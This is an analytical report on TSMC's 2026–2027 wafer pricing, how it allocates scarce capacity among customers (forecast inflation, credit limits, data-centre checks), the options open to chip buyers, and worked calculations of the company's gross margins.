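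A 10% increase in wafer prices lowers a company's margin by 4 to 5 points only if the company spends 40% to 50% of its revenue on wafers. A 20% increase has the same effect on a company that spends 20% to 25%. The hypothetical accelerator designer spends 3.5%, so a 10% increase would lower its margin by about a third of a point.

A design house might sell a chip for $5.00 that costs $3.00 to make, including $2.00 for the wafer. If the wafer price rises 10%, the chip costs $3.20 to make. The gross margin falls from 40% to 36%, and the design house loses a tenth of its gross profit. To restore the 40% margin, it would have to charge $5.33, or 6.7% more, but its customers may be able to buy a similar chip from someone else.

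The higher costs should reach finished products around March or April 2027, because chips take time to pass through the supply chain, so design houses are trying to agree new prices with their customers before April. TechSpot reports that the lowest-priced chips are the hardest to reprice and that some companies are ready to drop products or leave markets. These companies would instead use the wafers for custom AI chips and specialised power-management chips. A modest price increase at the foundry could therefore leave some makers of ordinary electronics without a part they depend on, which would cost them far more than a few extra cents per chip.

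### Why buyers ask for too much

Rationing gives customers a strong reason to ask for more wafers than they need, as the accelerator example shows. One wafer yields 38 good processors, enough for 19 accelerators, which bring the designer $427,500 of gross profit. After a 10% price increase, the wafer costs $22,000. If the designer has the memory and packaging to go with it, an extra wafer is worth ordering even if the designer has only about a 5% chance of needing it and would lose its full cost otherwise.

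A 15% surcharge on that wafer is $3,300. It brings TSMC more money, but it will hardly discourage a designer who stands to earn over a hundred times that amount. It may discourage customers with thin margins more, but they are not the main cause of the shortage.

Customers can also ask for too much without exaggerating. If five companies each expect to win 30% of the accelerator market, together they will order enough for 150% of it. Wei described something like this on TSMC's July call with analysts, saying that each customer's figures were true but the total was not. He said that chief executives have to be aggressive, and conceded that TSMC's own judgement of demand might be wrong.

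### How TSMC decides who gets wafers

A customer's place in the queue depends first on how early it commits. TSMC compares customers' total forecasts with its own estimate of the whole market. In the five-company example, it would have to cut requests by a third on average. TSMC does not publish how it makes such cuts or whether it cuts every customer equally. If it used a fixed rule, customers would soon learn to ask for 50% more than they needed.

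A design house can inflate its forecast at no cost, so evidence from outside the order book is valuable to TSMC. A cloud company's building with a power supply is good evidence because it is hard to fake. By October TSMC was sending its own teams to check the progress and electricity supply of data centres in the United States, according to 张's transcript of the third-quarter call. Wei said the findings were good and the cloud companies were well prepared. TSMC would still be paid for chips that sat unused in a warehouse, but their owner would order less the next year, and another customer could have used the wafers.

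AI data centres increasingly need general-purpose processors alongside accelerators, and one type is of limited use without the other. Wei said in July that TSMC was working with customers to allocate wafers so that supplies of the different chips stayed in balance. An accelerator designer could therefore receive less than it asked for even if its forecast was sound.

Customers with more wafers than they need may not sell their places in the queue. After rumours that some were doing so, Wei repeated in October that TSMC strictly forbids subletting and auctioning, according to 三立新聞網's *台積電、馬斯克Terafab「談新廠合作」？魏哲家首度鬆口了*. The ban stops customers from buying wafers at TSMC's price and reselling them for more during the shortage. It also stops latecomers from buying capacity from another customer. There seems to be a narrow exception for a few companies that cooperate by licensing masks, the patterned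 plates that carry a chip's design.

Design houses now compete on capacity. DIGITIMES reported in August that several of them saw a stable and sufficient supply of wafers as one of the main things customers look for, along with technology and cost. Long-term contracts and deals to book whole blocks of capacity had returned. This favours design houses that already have wafers. They are a safer choice for a cloud company that wants a custom chip, and each new order helps them secure more supply.

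### The November report on credit limits

In November 2026, reports appeared that TSMC had begun to consider customers' ability to pay as well as how many wafers they needed. STAR Market Daily's *什么信号？台积电调整产能分配机制 客户财务健康度成硬指标* (2026) gives the fullest account. TSMC reportedly sets a credit limit for each customer based on its balance sheet, then considers past losses, product strength and longer-term prospects. A customer whose orders exceed the limit must cover the difference in cash. Some customers must also prepay to reserve capacity.

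If a design house has a limit of $500 million and orders $800 million of wafers, it would need $300 million in cash. A design house that can borrow easily would barely notice, but one that cannot would have to order less.

The report's only known source is an article in Taiwan's Commercial Times that cited unnamed industry insiders. STAR Market Daily credits that article, and so does Cailian Press's *AI循环融资疑虑升温 台积电拟根据各公司信用额度供应产能* (2026), published a few hours earlier. TechSpot took its version from the Chinese site Kuai Keji, which credited industry sources but gave the same terms, so both were probably repeating the Commercial Times too. Coverage by these four outlets therefore does not make the story more certain.

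Some parts of this account are better supported than others. Wei himself has confirmed the data-centre checks, and STAR Market Daily reports that TSMC held NT$234.2 billion in advance payments from customers at the end of June. That is about $7.3 billion, or two to three weeks of sales, so most customers were evidently not paying far ahead.

The evidence for a recent tightening of payment terms is weaker. If TSMC had moved many customers to cash terms, it should be collecting payment faster. But its customers took an average of 29 days to pay in the second quarter and 28 in the third, according to the company's results. Those figures would not reflect a change made in October or November, or one that affected only a few small customers.

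Credit limits may not be new. International accounting rules already require companies to estimate how much of what customers owe them will go unpaid, using past losses and the outlook, and the insiders' description closely resembles this routine estimate. TSMC likely has credit limits, and it is fairly likely that it asks for cash above them. It is uncertain whether a customer's finances now decide who gets scarce wafers, because only the insiders claim this. STAR Market Daily says Wei listed cloud companies' finances among the things TSMC considers when it plans capacity, but that concerns how much TSMC builds more than whom it serves first.

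Paying early also costs money. A customer that pays for a $20,000 wafer six months early loses $500 if it borrows at 5% a year and $1,200 if it borrows at 12%. For the weaker borrower, this equals a 6% price increase. Wei's pledge does not cover payment terms on either reading, so TSMC could make wafers more expensive for such customers by requiring earlier payment and still truthfully say it had not raised their price.

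### Who gains and who loses

This kind of rationing suits large companies that ordered early and have plenty of cash. Nvidia and the biggest cloud companies can commit years ahead, prepay easily and show TSMC's inspectors a finished data centre. They also pay less for the wafers than they would at an auction. Industry sources told STAR Market Daily that large AI projects would probably receive advanced wafers first and that small ones would find it much harder to get them.

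Companies that design custom chips for cloud companies have plenty of orders but need a lot of cash. They pay for wafers as soon as TSMC finishes them, but their own customers don't pay until the chips are packaged and delivered. Alchip, one such company in Taiwan, expects a new American project to bring in about $1 billion in 2027, starting in the second quarter, according to TechSpot. If wafers cost 60% of that revenue and Alchip were paid four months after buying them, the project would tie up roughly $270 million. STAR Market Daily reports that Alchip, its competitor GUC and MediaTek are all arranging finance through bank loans, convertible bonds or new shares sold abroad. These companies may now care as much about how much a cloud company will pay in advance as about the price it agrees to.

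Neoclouds, the smaller cloud companies that rent out AI accelerators, are more exposed than large technology companies. They mostly buy from Nvidia and other designers, so TSMC's credit limits do not apply to them directly. But TSMC may see a designer that relies on financially weak customers as a worse credit risk, and its inspectors may find a neocloud's half-built data centre less convincing than Microsoft's. Four listed neoclouds had net debt of about 7.5 times their annual earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, compared with about 0.1 times for six large technology companies, according to brokers' figures in STAR Market Daily.

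DIGITIMES reported on 23 November that neoclouds were finding it harder to get loans after new American export restrictions, which aim to stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips in Southeast Asian data centres. Some chip designers invest in their own customers, which can help a neocloud that banks turn down. Wei said in July that TSMC does not invest in its customers.

Makers of phones and other consumer goods lose out in a less visible way. Their chips earn less per wafer, so they have less reason to over-order and less money to prepay. TSMC's low price protects them from being outbid, but only for the wafers they receive.

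### What a buyer can do

A design house that needs more chips has five main options. The delays below come mostly from Wei's statements, but the packaging delay and the cost of a second design are rough assumptions.

| Option | Extra cost | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Commit early | Cash tied up, and wafers it may not need | Two to three years for a new product |
| Pay for extra volume | 10–15% above the new base price | Months, if TSMC has room |
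| Move from 3nm to 2nm | About 50% more per wafer, plus a redesign | One to two years, longer for a team new to the node |
| Use another packaging supplier | A new package design and perhaps more spoiled units | About a year |
| Qualify a second foundry | A second design, perhaps $300 million | About five years |

Committing early is the only reliable way to get a large volume, but it is expensive if the forecast is too high. A company that contracts for 10,000 wafers at $22,000 each and uses only 8,000 has in effect paid $27,500 per wafer used, or 25% more. If it contracts for 8,000 and buys another 2,000 at a 15% surcharge, its average cost rises by only 3%. The smaller commitment is clearly better when extra wafers are available, but in 2026 they often were not, and an accelerator designer loses much more from missing wafers than from unused ones. A phone-chip designer, with thin margins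 and steadier sales, has better reason to commit cautiously and pay the surcharge when it needs more wafers.

Moving to a newer node rarely saves money. At the rumoured prices of $20,000 for a wafer on the older node and $30,000 for a 2nm wafer, a chip designer needs 50% more good chips from each 2nm wafer to keep its cost per chip the same, so the chip would have to shrink by about a third. New nodes usually shrink chips by less than that. TSMC expects A14, the generation after 2nm, to fit only about 20% more circuitry into the same area.

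Supply is a better reason to move. TSMC told investors in October that its annual 2nm capacity would more than double in 2027. But 3nm capacity is growing too. A new plant in Tainan is due to start in the first half of 2027, shortly before the one in Arizona. A company that began a redesign now might finish just as 3nm wafers became easier to get. Going back to 5nm is less promising while TSMC is converting 5nm tools to 3nm.

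Another packaging supplier helps only customers that already have wafers. One option is Intel, whose EMIB-T packaging method Wei welcomed in July. ASE, the large Taiwanese packaging and testing company, has little spare capacity. Its chief operating officer, Tien Wu, said in June that AI demand had instantly used up all the capacity ASE had prepared over several years, and he was open to raising prices, according to DIGITIMES's *日月光吳田玉：AI一口氣塞爆產能 鬆口封測漲價有3層考量* (2026).

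A packaging failure is costly because it also ruins good processors and memory. In the example, about $5,050 of parts and work goes into each package. If a new supplier spoiled 10% of packages and the old one spoiled 2%, each working accelerator from the new supplier would cost about $460 more, over four times the effect of TSMC's price increase. A designer earning $22,500 per accelerator should still accept the extra cost if packaging is the only thing limiting its sales.

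Price is the weakest reason to use a second foundry. If a rival charged 20% less than TSMC's new price and achieved the same yield, the design house would save about $230 per accelerator and would have to sell about 1.3 million of them to recover $300 million in design costs. If the rival's yield were 48% instead of 60%, the design house would save nothing. The stronger reasons are protection against another shortage and a credible alternative in price talks. Only a very large company can expect either benefit to cover the cost of the work, and a company that started in late 2026 would probably not reach high-volume production at the second foundry before 2031.

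## What the pricing policy does to TSMC's margins

TSMC became much more profitable while Wei declined to charge as much as the shortage would allow. Its gross margin was 59.9% in 2025, up 3.8 percentage points from 2024, according to BitcoinMiningStock's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company Limited Q4 FY2025 Earnings Call*. Gross margin rose quickly in the first half of 2026 and then slipped. The table includes the operating margin, which also deducts research and administrative costs.

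| Quarter | Gross margin | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 59.5% | 50.6% |
| Q4 2025 | 62.3% | 54.0% |
| Q1 2026 | 66.2% | 58.1% |
| Q2 2026 | 67.7% | 60.3% |
| Q3 2026, guidance | 65–67% | 56–58% |
| Q3 2026, actual | 66.4% | 58.7% |
| Q4 2026, guidance | 65–67% | 56.5–58.5% |

Analysts had expected the dip in gross margin. Their average forecast for the third quarter was 66.5%, according to 东方财富网's *台积电第三季度毛利率为66.4% 预估66.5％* (2026). For the fourth quarter, 张 reports an average forecast of 66.1%, almost exactly the middle of TSMC's guidance. Neither quarter includes the price increases reported for 2027.

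Net profit is a worse guide to pricing because in the second quarter it included NT$63 billion of gains on TSMC's shares in Vanguard, which are unrelated to wafer prices.

### How margins rose without a price shock

On the July call, chief financial officer Wendell Huang referred to six factors that determine TSMC's profitability. He did not list them, but TSMC has on earlier calls.

| Factor | How it works | Effect in 2026 |
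|---|---|---|
| New technology | A new node bears the cost of its plants before they reach full output | Negative, mainly from the third quarter |
| Pricing | TSMC charges more for the same wafer | Probably positive, size undisclosed |
| Cost reduction | The same machines and staff produce more wafers | Positive |
| Capacity utilisation | Fuller plants spread fixed costs over more wafers | Positive |
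| Technology mix | Sales shift between more and less profitable nodes | Unclear |
| Exchange rate | Customers pay mostly in US dollars, but most costs are in Taiwan dollars | Positive in the first and third quarters |

Management attributed the 3.9-point rise in the first quarter to lower costs, high utilisation and a favourable exchange rate, according to AlphaSense's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings*. Huang gave a similar explanation for the second quarter, saying that lower costs and slightly higher utilisation had outweighed the expense of running plants overseas.

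TSMC's July results (TSMC, 2026) show that sales rose by NT$136 billion from the first quarter to the second, while production costs rose by only NT$27 billion. The additional sales therefore earned a gross margin of 80%, the same figure Wei had enviously given for memory makers in June. TSMC achieved this without a general price increase between the two quarters because its existing plants were producing more.

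The exchange rate helped more year over year. Third-quarter revenue rose 41.2% in US dollars but 50.9% in Taiwan dollars (Nordqvist, 2026, *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*), so each US dollar of sales was worth almost 7% more in Taiwan dollars than a year earlier. If all of TSMC's costs had been in Taiwan dollars, that alone would have lifted its gross margin from 59.5% to 62.1%, accounting for 2.6 of the 6.9 percentage points it gained. The actual contribution was smaller because TSMC pays for its American plants and some of its materials in other currencies.

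Management did not credit pricing in any of these quarters, but pricing probably helped. TSMC's 2026 increase took effect in January, just as the margin jumped. If prices rose 5% to 10% on nodes that bring in about 60% of revenue, and costs did not change, the margin would have gone from 62.3% to between 63.4% and 64.4%, accounting for about one to two points of the 3.9-point rise. Even if Huang is right that pricing gains only cover inflation, the margin would have risen less without the price increase.

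### What pulls margins down

A new node is expensive at first because its machines depreciate at the same rate however few wafers they make. TSMC writes off most machinery over five years, so an illustrative plant with $10 billion of equipment would have $500 million of depreciation a quarter. If it made 20,000 wafers in its first full quarter, depreciation would come to $25,000 per wafer. At 60,000 wafers a quarter, it would fall to about $8,300. If the wafers sold for $30,000, the rumoured price for 2nm, the plant would go from barely profitable to very profitable without any change in price.

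Huang told investors in July that the 2nm ramp would take 3 to 4 points off the gross margin in the second half of 2026. This effect, called margin dilution, occurs when new production earns a lower margin than the average. In the third quarter, 2nm brought in 8% of wafer revenue. Dilution of 3 to 4 points in that quarter would mean that 2nm earned a gross margin of only about 20% to 32%, compared with around 70% for everything else. This estimate is rough because Huang's figure covers the whole half-year and 2nm's share is still growing.

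TSMC offset more than half of the dilution. Its margin fell by 1.3 points in the third quarter, less than the 1.7 points implied by the midpoint of its guidance. Sales and the operating margin both exceeded their forecast ranges, according to 三立新聞網's *台積Q3法說／毛利率稀釋 黃仁昭說明* (2026). A weaker Taiwan dollar probably lifted the margin by up to 0.4 points.

2nm should weigh less on TSMC's margins over time. Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿* summarises TSMC's management as saying in October 2025 that 2nm would eventually be more profitable than 3nm, and that 3nm's margin would reach the company average during 2026. But TSMC plans to more than double its annual 2nm capacity in 2027, so some 2nm plants will still be new then, and A14 is due to start lowering margins in the same way in 2028.

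Overseas plants are a longer-lasting problem. In July Huang expected them to take 2 to 3 points off the margin in the early years and 3 to 4 points later. By October Huang had lowered the estimate for 2026 to nearly 2 points because of TSMC's larger scale and cost savings, but still expected a reduction of 3 to 4 points in the next several years as more American plants start up.

Charging more for American wafers does not necessarily prevent this dilution. Suppose a $20,000 wafer made in Taiwan costs TSMC $6,800 to make, a gross margin of 66%. If the American version sells for 15% more, the premium Tom's Hardware reported in 2025, TSMC can spend another $3,000 making it and still earn the same $13,200, but its margin on that wafer would be only 57%. Overseas plants can therefore lower TSMC's margin without reducing what it earns per wafer.

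A 1% rise in the Taiwan dollar would also lower TSMC's margin by up to a third of a percentage point from its third-quarter level. TSMC's fourth-quarter guidance assumes 31.8 Taiwan dollars to the US dollar, compared with an average of about 32 in the third quarter. That small change could explain as much as half of the 0.4-point fall in the midpoint of the guidance, although Huang attributed the fall to 2nm and overseas plants.

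Input costs are harder to measure from outside. The inflated tool prices Wei complained about will affect the margin only gradually, as TSMC depreciates the machines. Electricity and material costs affect it sooner. The Korean report that 金融界 relayed in October also says TSMC plans to raise the price of its most advanced wafers by a further 6% to 8% in early 2027 because of manufacturing and electricity costs.

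### Does expansion need margins this high?

In July TSMC raised its 2026 capital budget from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion. Analysts had expected $53.6 billion, according to S&P Global (2026). Wei said the main reason was growing demand, and the second was rising tool prices. TSMC kept the budget unchanged in October. It had spent roughly $40 billion by the end of September, so it has to spend about $20 billion in the fourth quarter to reach the bottom of the range.

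On the same July call, Wei added $100 billion to TSMC's planned investment in Arizona, bringing the total to $265 billion. The money is for advanced packaging and more plants making chips at 2nm and below. Wei thought there would be at least four more plants, but gave no timetable and said the pace would depend on the market. Spread over ten years, the $265 billion would come to $26.5 billion a year, less than a quarter of the $116 billion a year that TSMC's operations would bring in at the third quarter's rate.

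Wei says margins have to be "enough" to pay for expansion. One way to test this is to calculate how far the gross margin could fall before TSMC ran short of cash. At the third quarter's rate, TSMC sells about $187 billion of chips and packaging a year and pays nearly $20 billion in dividends. The table uses the 2027 capital spending forecasts that 张 cites.

| Capital spending in 2027 | Cash left after dividends | Lowest gross margin that still covers both |
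|---|---|---|
| $75 billion (average forecast) | $21 billion | About 55% |
| $85 billion (Goldman Sachs) | $11 billion | About 60% |
| $90 billion (UBS) | $6 billion | About 63% |

These minimum margins are probably too high, because TSMC's sales are growing and lower profits would also mean lower taxes. TSMC could also draw on its $126 billion of cash and securities. Still, the table supports Wei's argument more than comparing cash flow with the average forecast does. At $75 billion of spending, the minimum is close to TSMC's long-term goal of 56% "and higher". At $90 billion, TSMC would have only about 3 points to spare before it had to use its savings.

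The spending will also reduce the margin. Each additional $10 billion of equipment adds about $2 billion a year in depreciation for five years, or about one percentage point of margin at the current rate of sales. The new plants' own sales will cover that cost if the plants fill up, but not if AI demand dips before 2030. A high margin now is partly insurance against such a dip.

TSMC appears to have more room when judged by return on equity, which compares profit with shareholders' investment. The company aims for a return in the high twenties, in percent, over a full business cycle, according to MarketBeat (2026), and earned 45.5% in the third quarter. Returns should be higher in a boom than in an average year, but 45.5% is still far above the target.

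### What a price increase does to the margin

At a gross margin of 67.7%, wafers that sell for $100 cost TSMC $32.30 to produce. If TSMC sells the same wafers for $105, the cost is still $32.30 and the margin rises to 69.2%. At $110 it is 70.6%. Costs usually change too, so the general formula is:

new margin = 1 − (1 − old margin) × (1 + cost increase) ÷ (1 + price increase)

| Price increase | Unit costs unchanged | Unit costs up 5% | Unit costs up 10% | Unit costs up 15% |
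|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 68.6% | 67.1% | 65.5% | 63.9% |
| 5% | 69.2% | 67.7% | 66.2% | 64.6% |
| 7.5% | 70.0% | 68.5% | 66.9% | 65.4% |
| 10% | 70.6% | 69.2% | 67.7% | 66.2% |

TSMC's margin rises only when its prices go up by a larger percentage than its unit costs. If unit costs rose 10%, the margin would fall even with a 7.5% price increase, the middle of Nikkei's range for base prices.

Modest price increases would leave TSMC's margin far below those of the memory makers. If its costs stayed the same, TSMC would have to charge about 2.3 times as much to reach the 86% margin that Wei attributed to them. The fourfold increase he has repeatedly ruled out would give it a margin of 92%. TSMC could cut its prices by 27% and still meet its 56% margin goal.

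This calculation assumes that customers buy the same mix of wafers, that the exchange rate doesn't change and that all prices change on the same day. The last assumption is the least realistic, because some customers will have contracts that fix their prices for longer, and increases differ by node and customer. If a 7.5% increase applied to only half of revenue at first, the margin would rise to 68.9% instead of 70%.

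### How much profit restraint gives up

TSMC expects its 2026 revenue to be about 44% higher than 2025's $122 billion, or roughly $176 billion. Each 1% price increase would therefore add about $1.8 billion a year to pre-tax profit, as long as customers keep buying the same amount.

| Price increase on all sales | Gross margin | Additional yearly profit before tax |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 69.2% | $9 billion |
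| 10% | 70.6% | $18 billion |
| 25% | 74.2% | $44 billion |
| 50% | 78.5% | $88 billion |
| 131% | 86% | $230 billion |

The last row overstates what TSMC gives up, since many phone and consumer-chip companies could not pay such prices. It is more realistic to assume that TSMC would raise prices only for HPC customers, who bring in 68% of revenue. If they accepted a 50% increase, TSMC would earn about $60 billion more, compared with $13 billion from a 7.5% increase for everyone. On those assumptions, TSMC gives up about $47 billion a year by choosing the smaller increase, equal to around 40% of its 2026 gross profit. If HPC customers would accept only a 25% increase, TSMC gives up about $17 billion.

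Nobody outside TSMC's sales talks knows which figure is more accurate. HPC also includes ordinary computer processors, whose makers could not absorb as large a price increase as Nvidia could. The estimates leave out the business TSMC might lose after 2030 if it angered its customers. But even by the lower figure, TSMC is giving up a significant amount of money in the short run.

The reported surcharge recovers little of it. If a fifth of HPC sales carried a 12.5% surcharge, TSMC would earn about $3 billion more a year, and its gross margin would rise by only about half a percentage point.

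### Do the 2027 increases protect margins or widen them?

When its costs rise, TSMC has to raise prices by a much larger dollar amount to keep the same gross margin. At a margin of 67.7%, a wafer that sells for $20,000 costs TSMC $6,460 to make. If that cost rises by 10%, or $646, a 3.2% price increase keeps TSMC's profit on the wafer the same, but keeping the margin at 67.7% takes a 10% increase, or $2,000. When TSMC or an analyst justifies a price increase as protecting margins, customers are therefore paying about $3.10 for every additional dollar of cost.

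Margin dilution from overseas plants is the best-documented new cost in the next few years. If it grew from 2 percentage points to 3 or 4, it would lower the margin as much as a 3% to 6% rise in TSMC's unit costs. If all of that growth came in 2027 and the margin started at 66.4%, the 5% to 10% price increases reported by Nikkei would produce a margin of about 66% to 68.5%. DIGITIMES's 3% to 6% would produce 65.5% to 67.5%. Another 3% of general cost inflation would lower each range by about a point.

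Those results are close to TSMC's current margin, so the price increases look more likely to protect it than to widen it much. That agrees with Huang's account of earlier years and with JPMorgan's view of the 2027 increases. TSMC would very probably still earn more dollars on each wafer than it does now, because a price increase of 5% or more would cover even a 15% rise in unit costs.

The margin could still widen for two reasons. The overseas dilution will probably grow over several years, while the price increases start in January. The 2nm node should also become more profitable as its first plants fill up, even if prices stay the same.

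TSMC's gross margin would rise more if the Korean report were correct. According to the report, the additional 6% to 8% comes on top of an earlier increase of 10% to 20%, which would raise the price of the most advanced wafers by 17% to 30% in total. If that increase applied to 2nm and 3nm wafers, which brought in 41% of wafer revenue in the third quarter, gross margin would reach about 68.5% to 70% before any rise in costs. The report's figures are far above those from Nikkei and DIGITIMES, so they are a weak basis for a forecast.

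TSMC's guidance for the first quarter of 2027 should be the first to include the new prices. A margin range well above 67%, at an exchange rate similar to the current one, would suggest that prices were rising faster than costs, although fuller plants could also raise margins.
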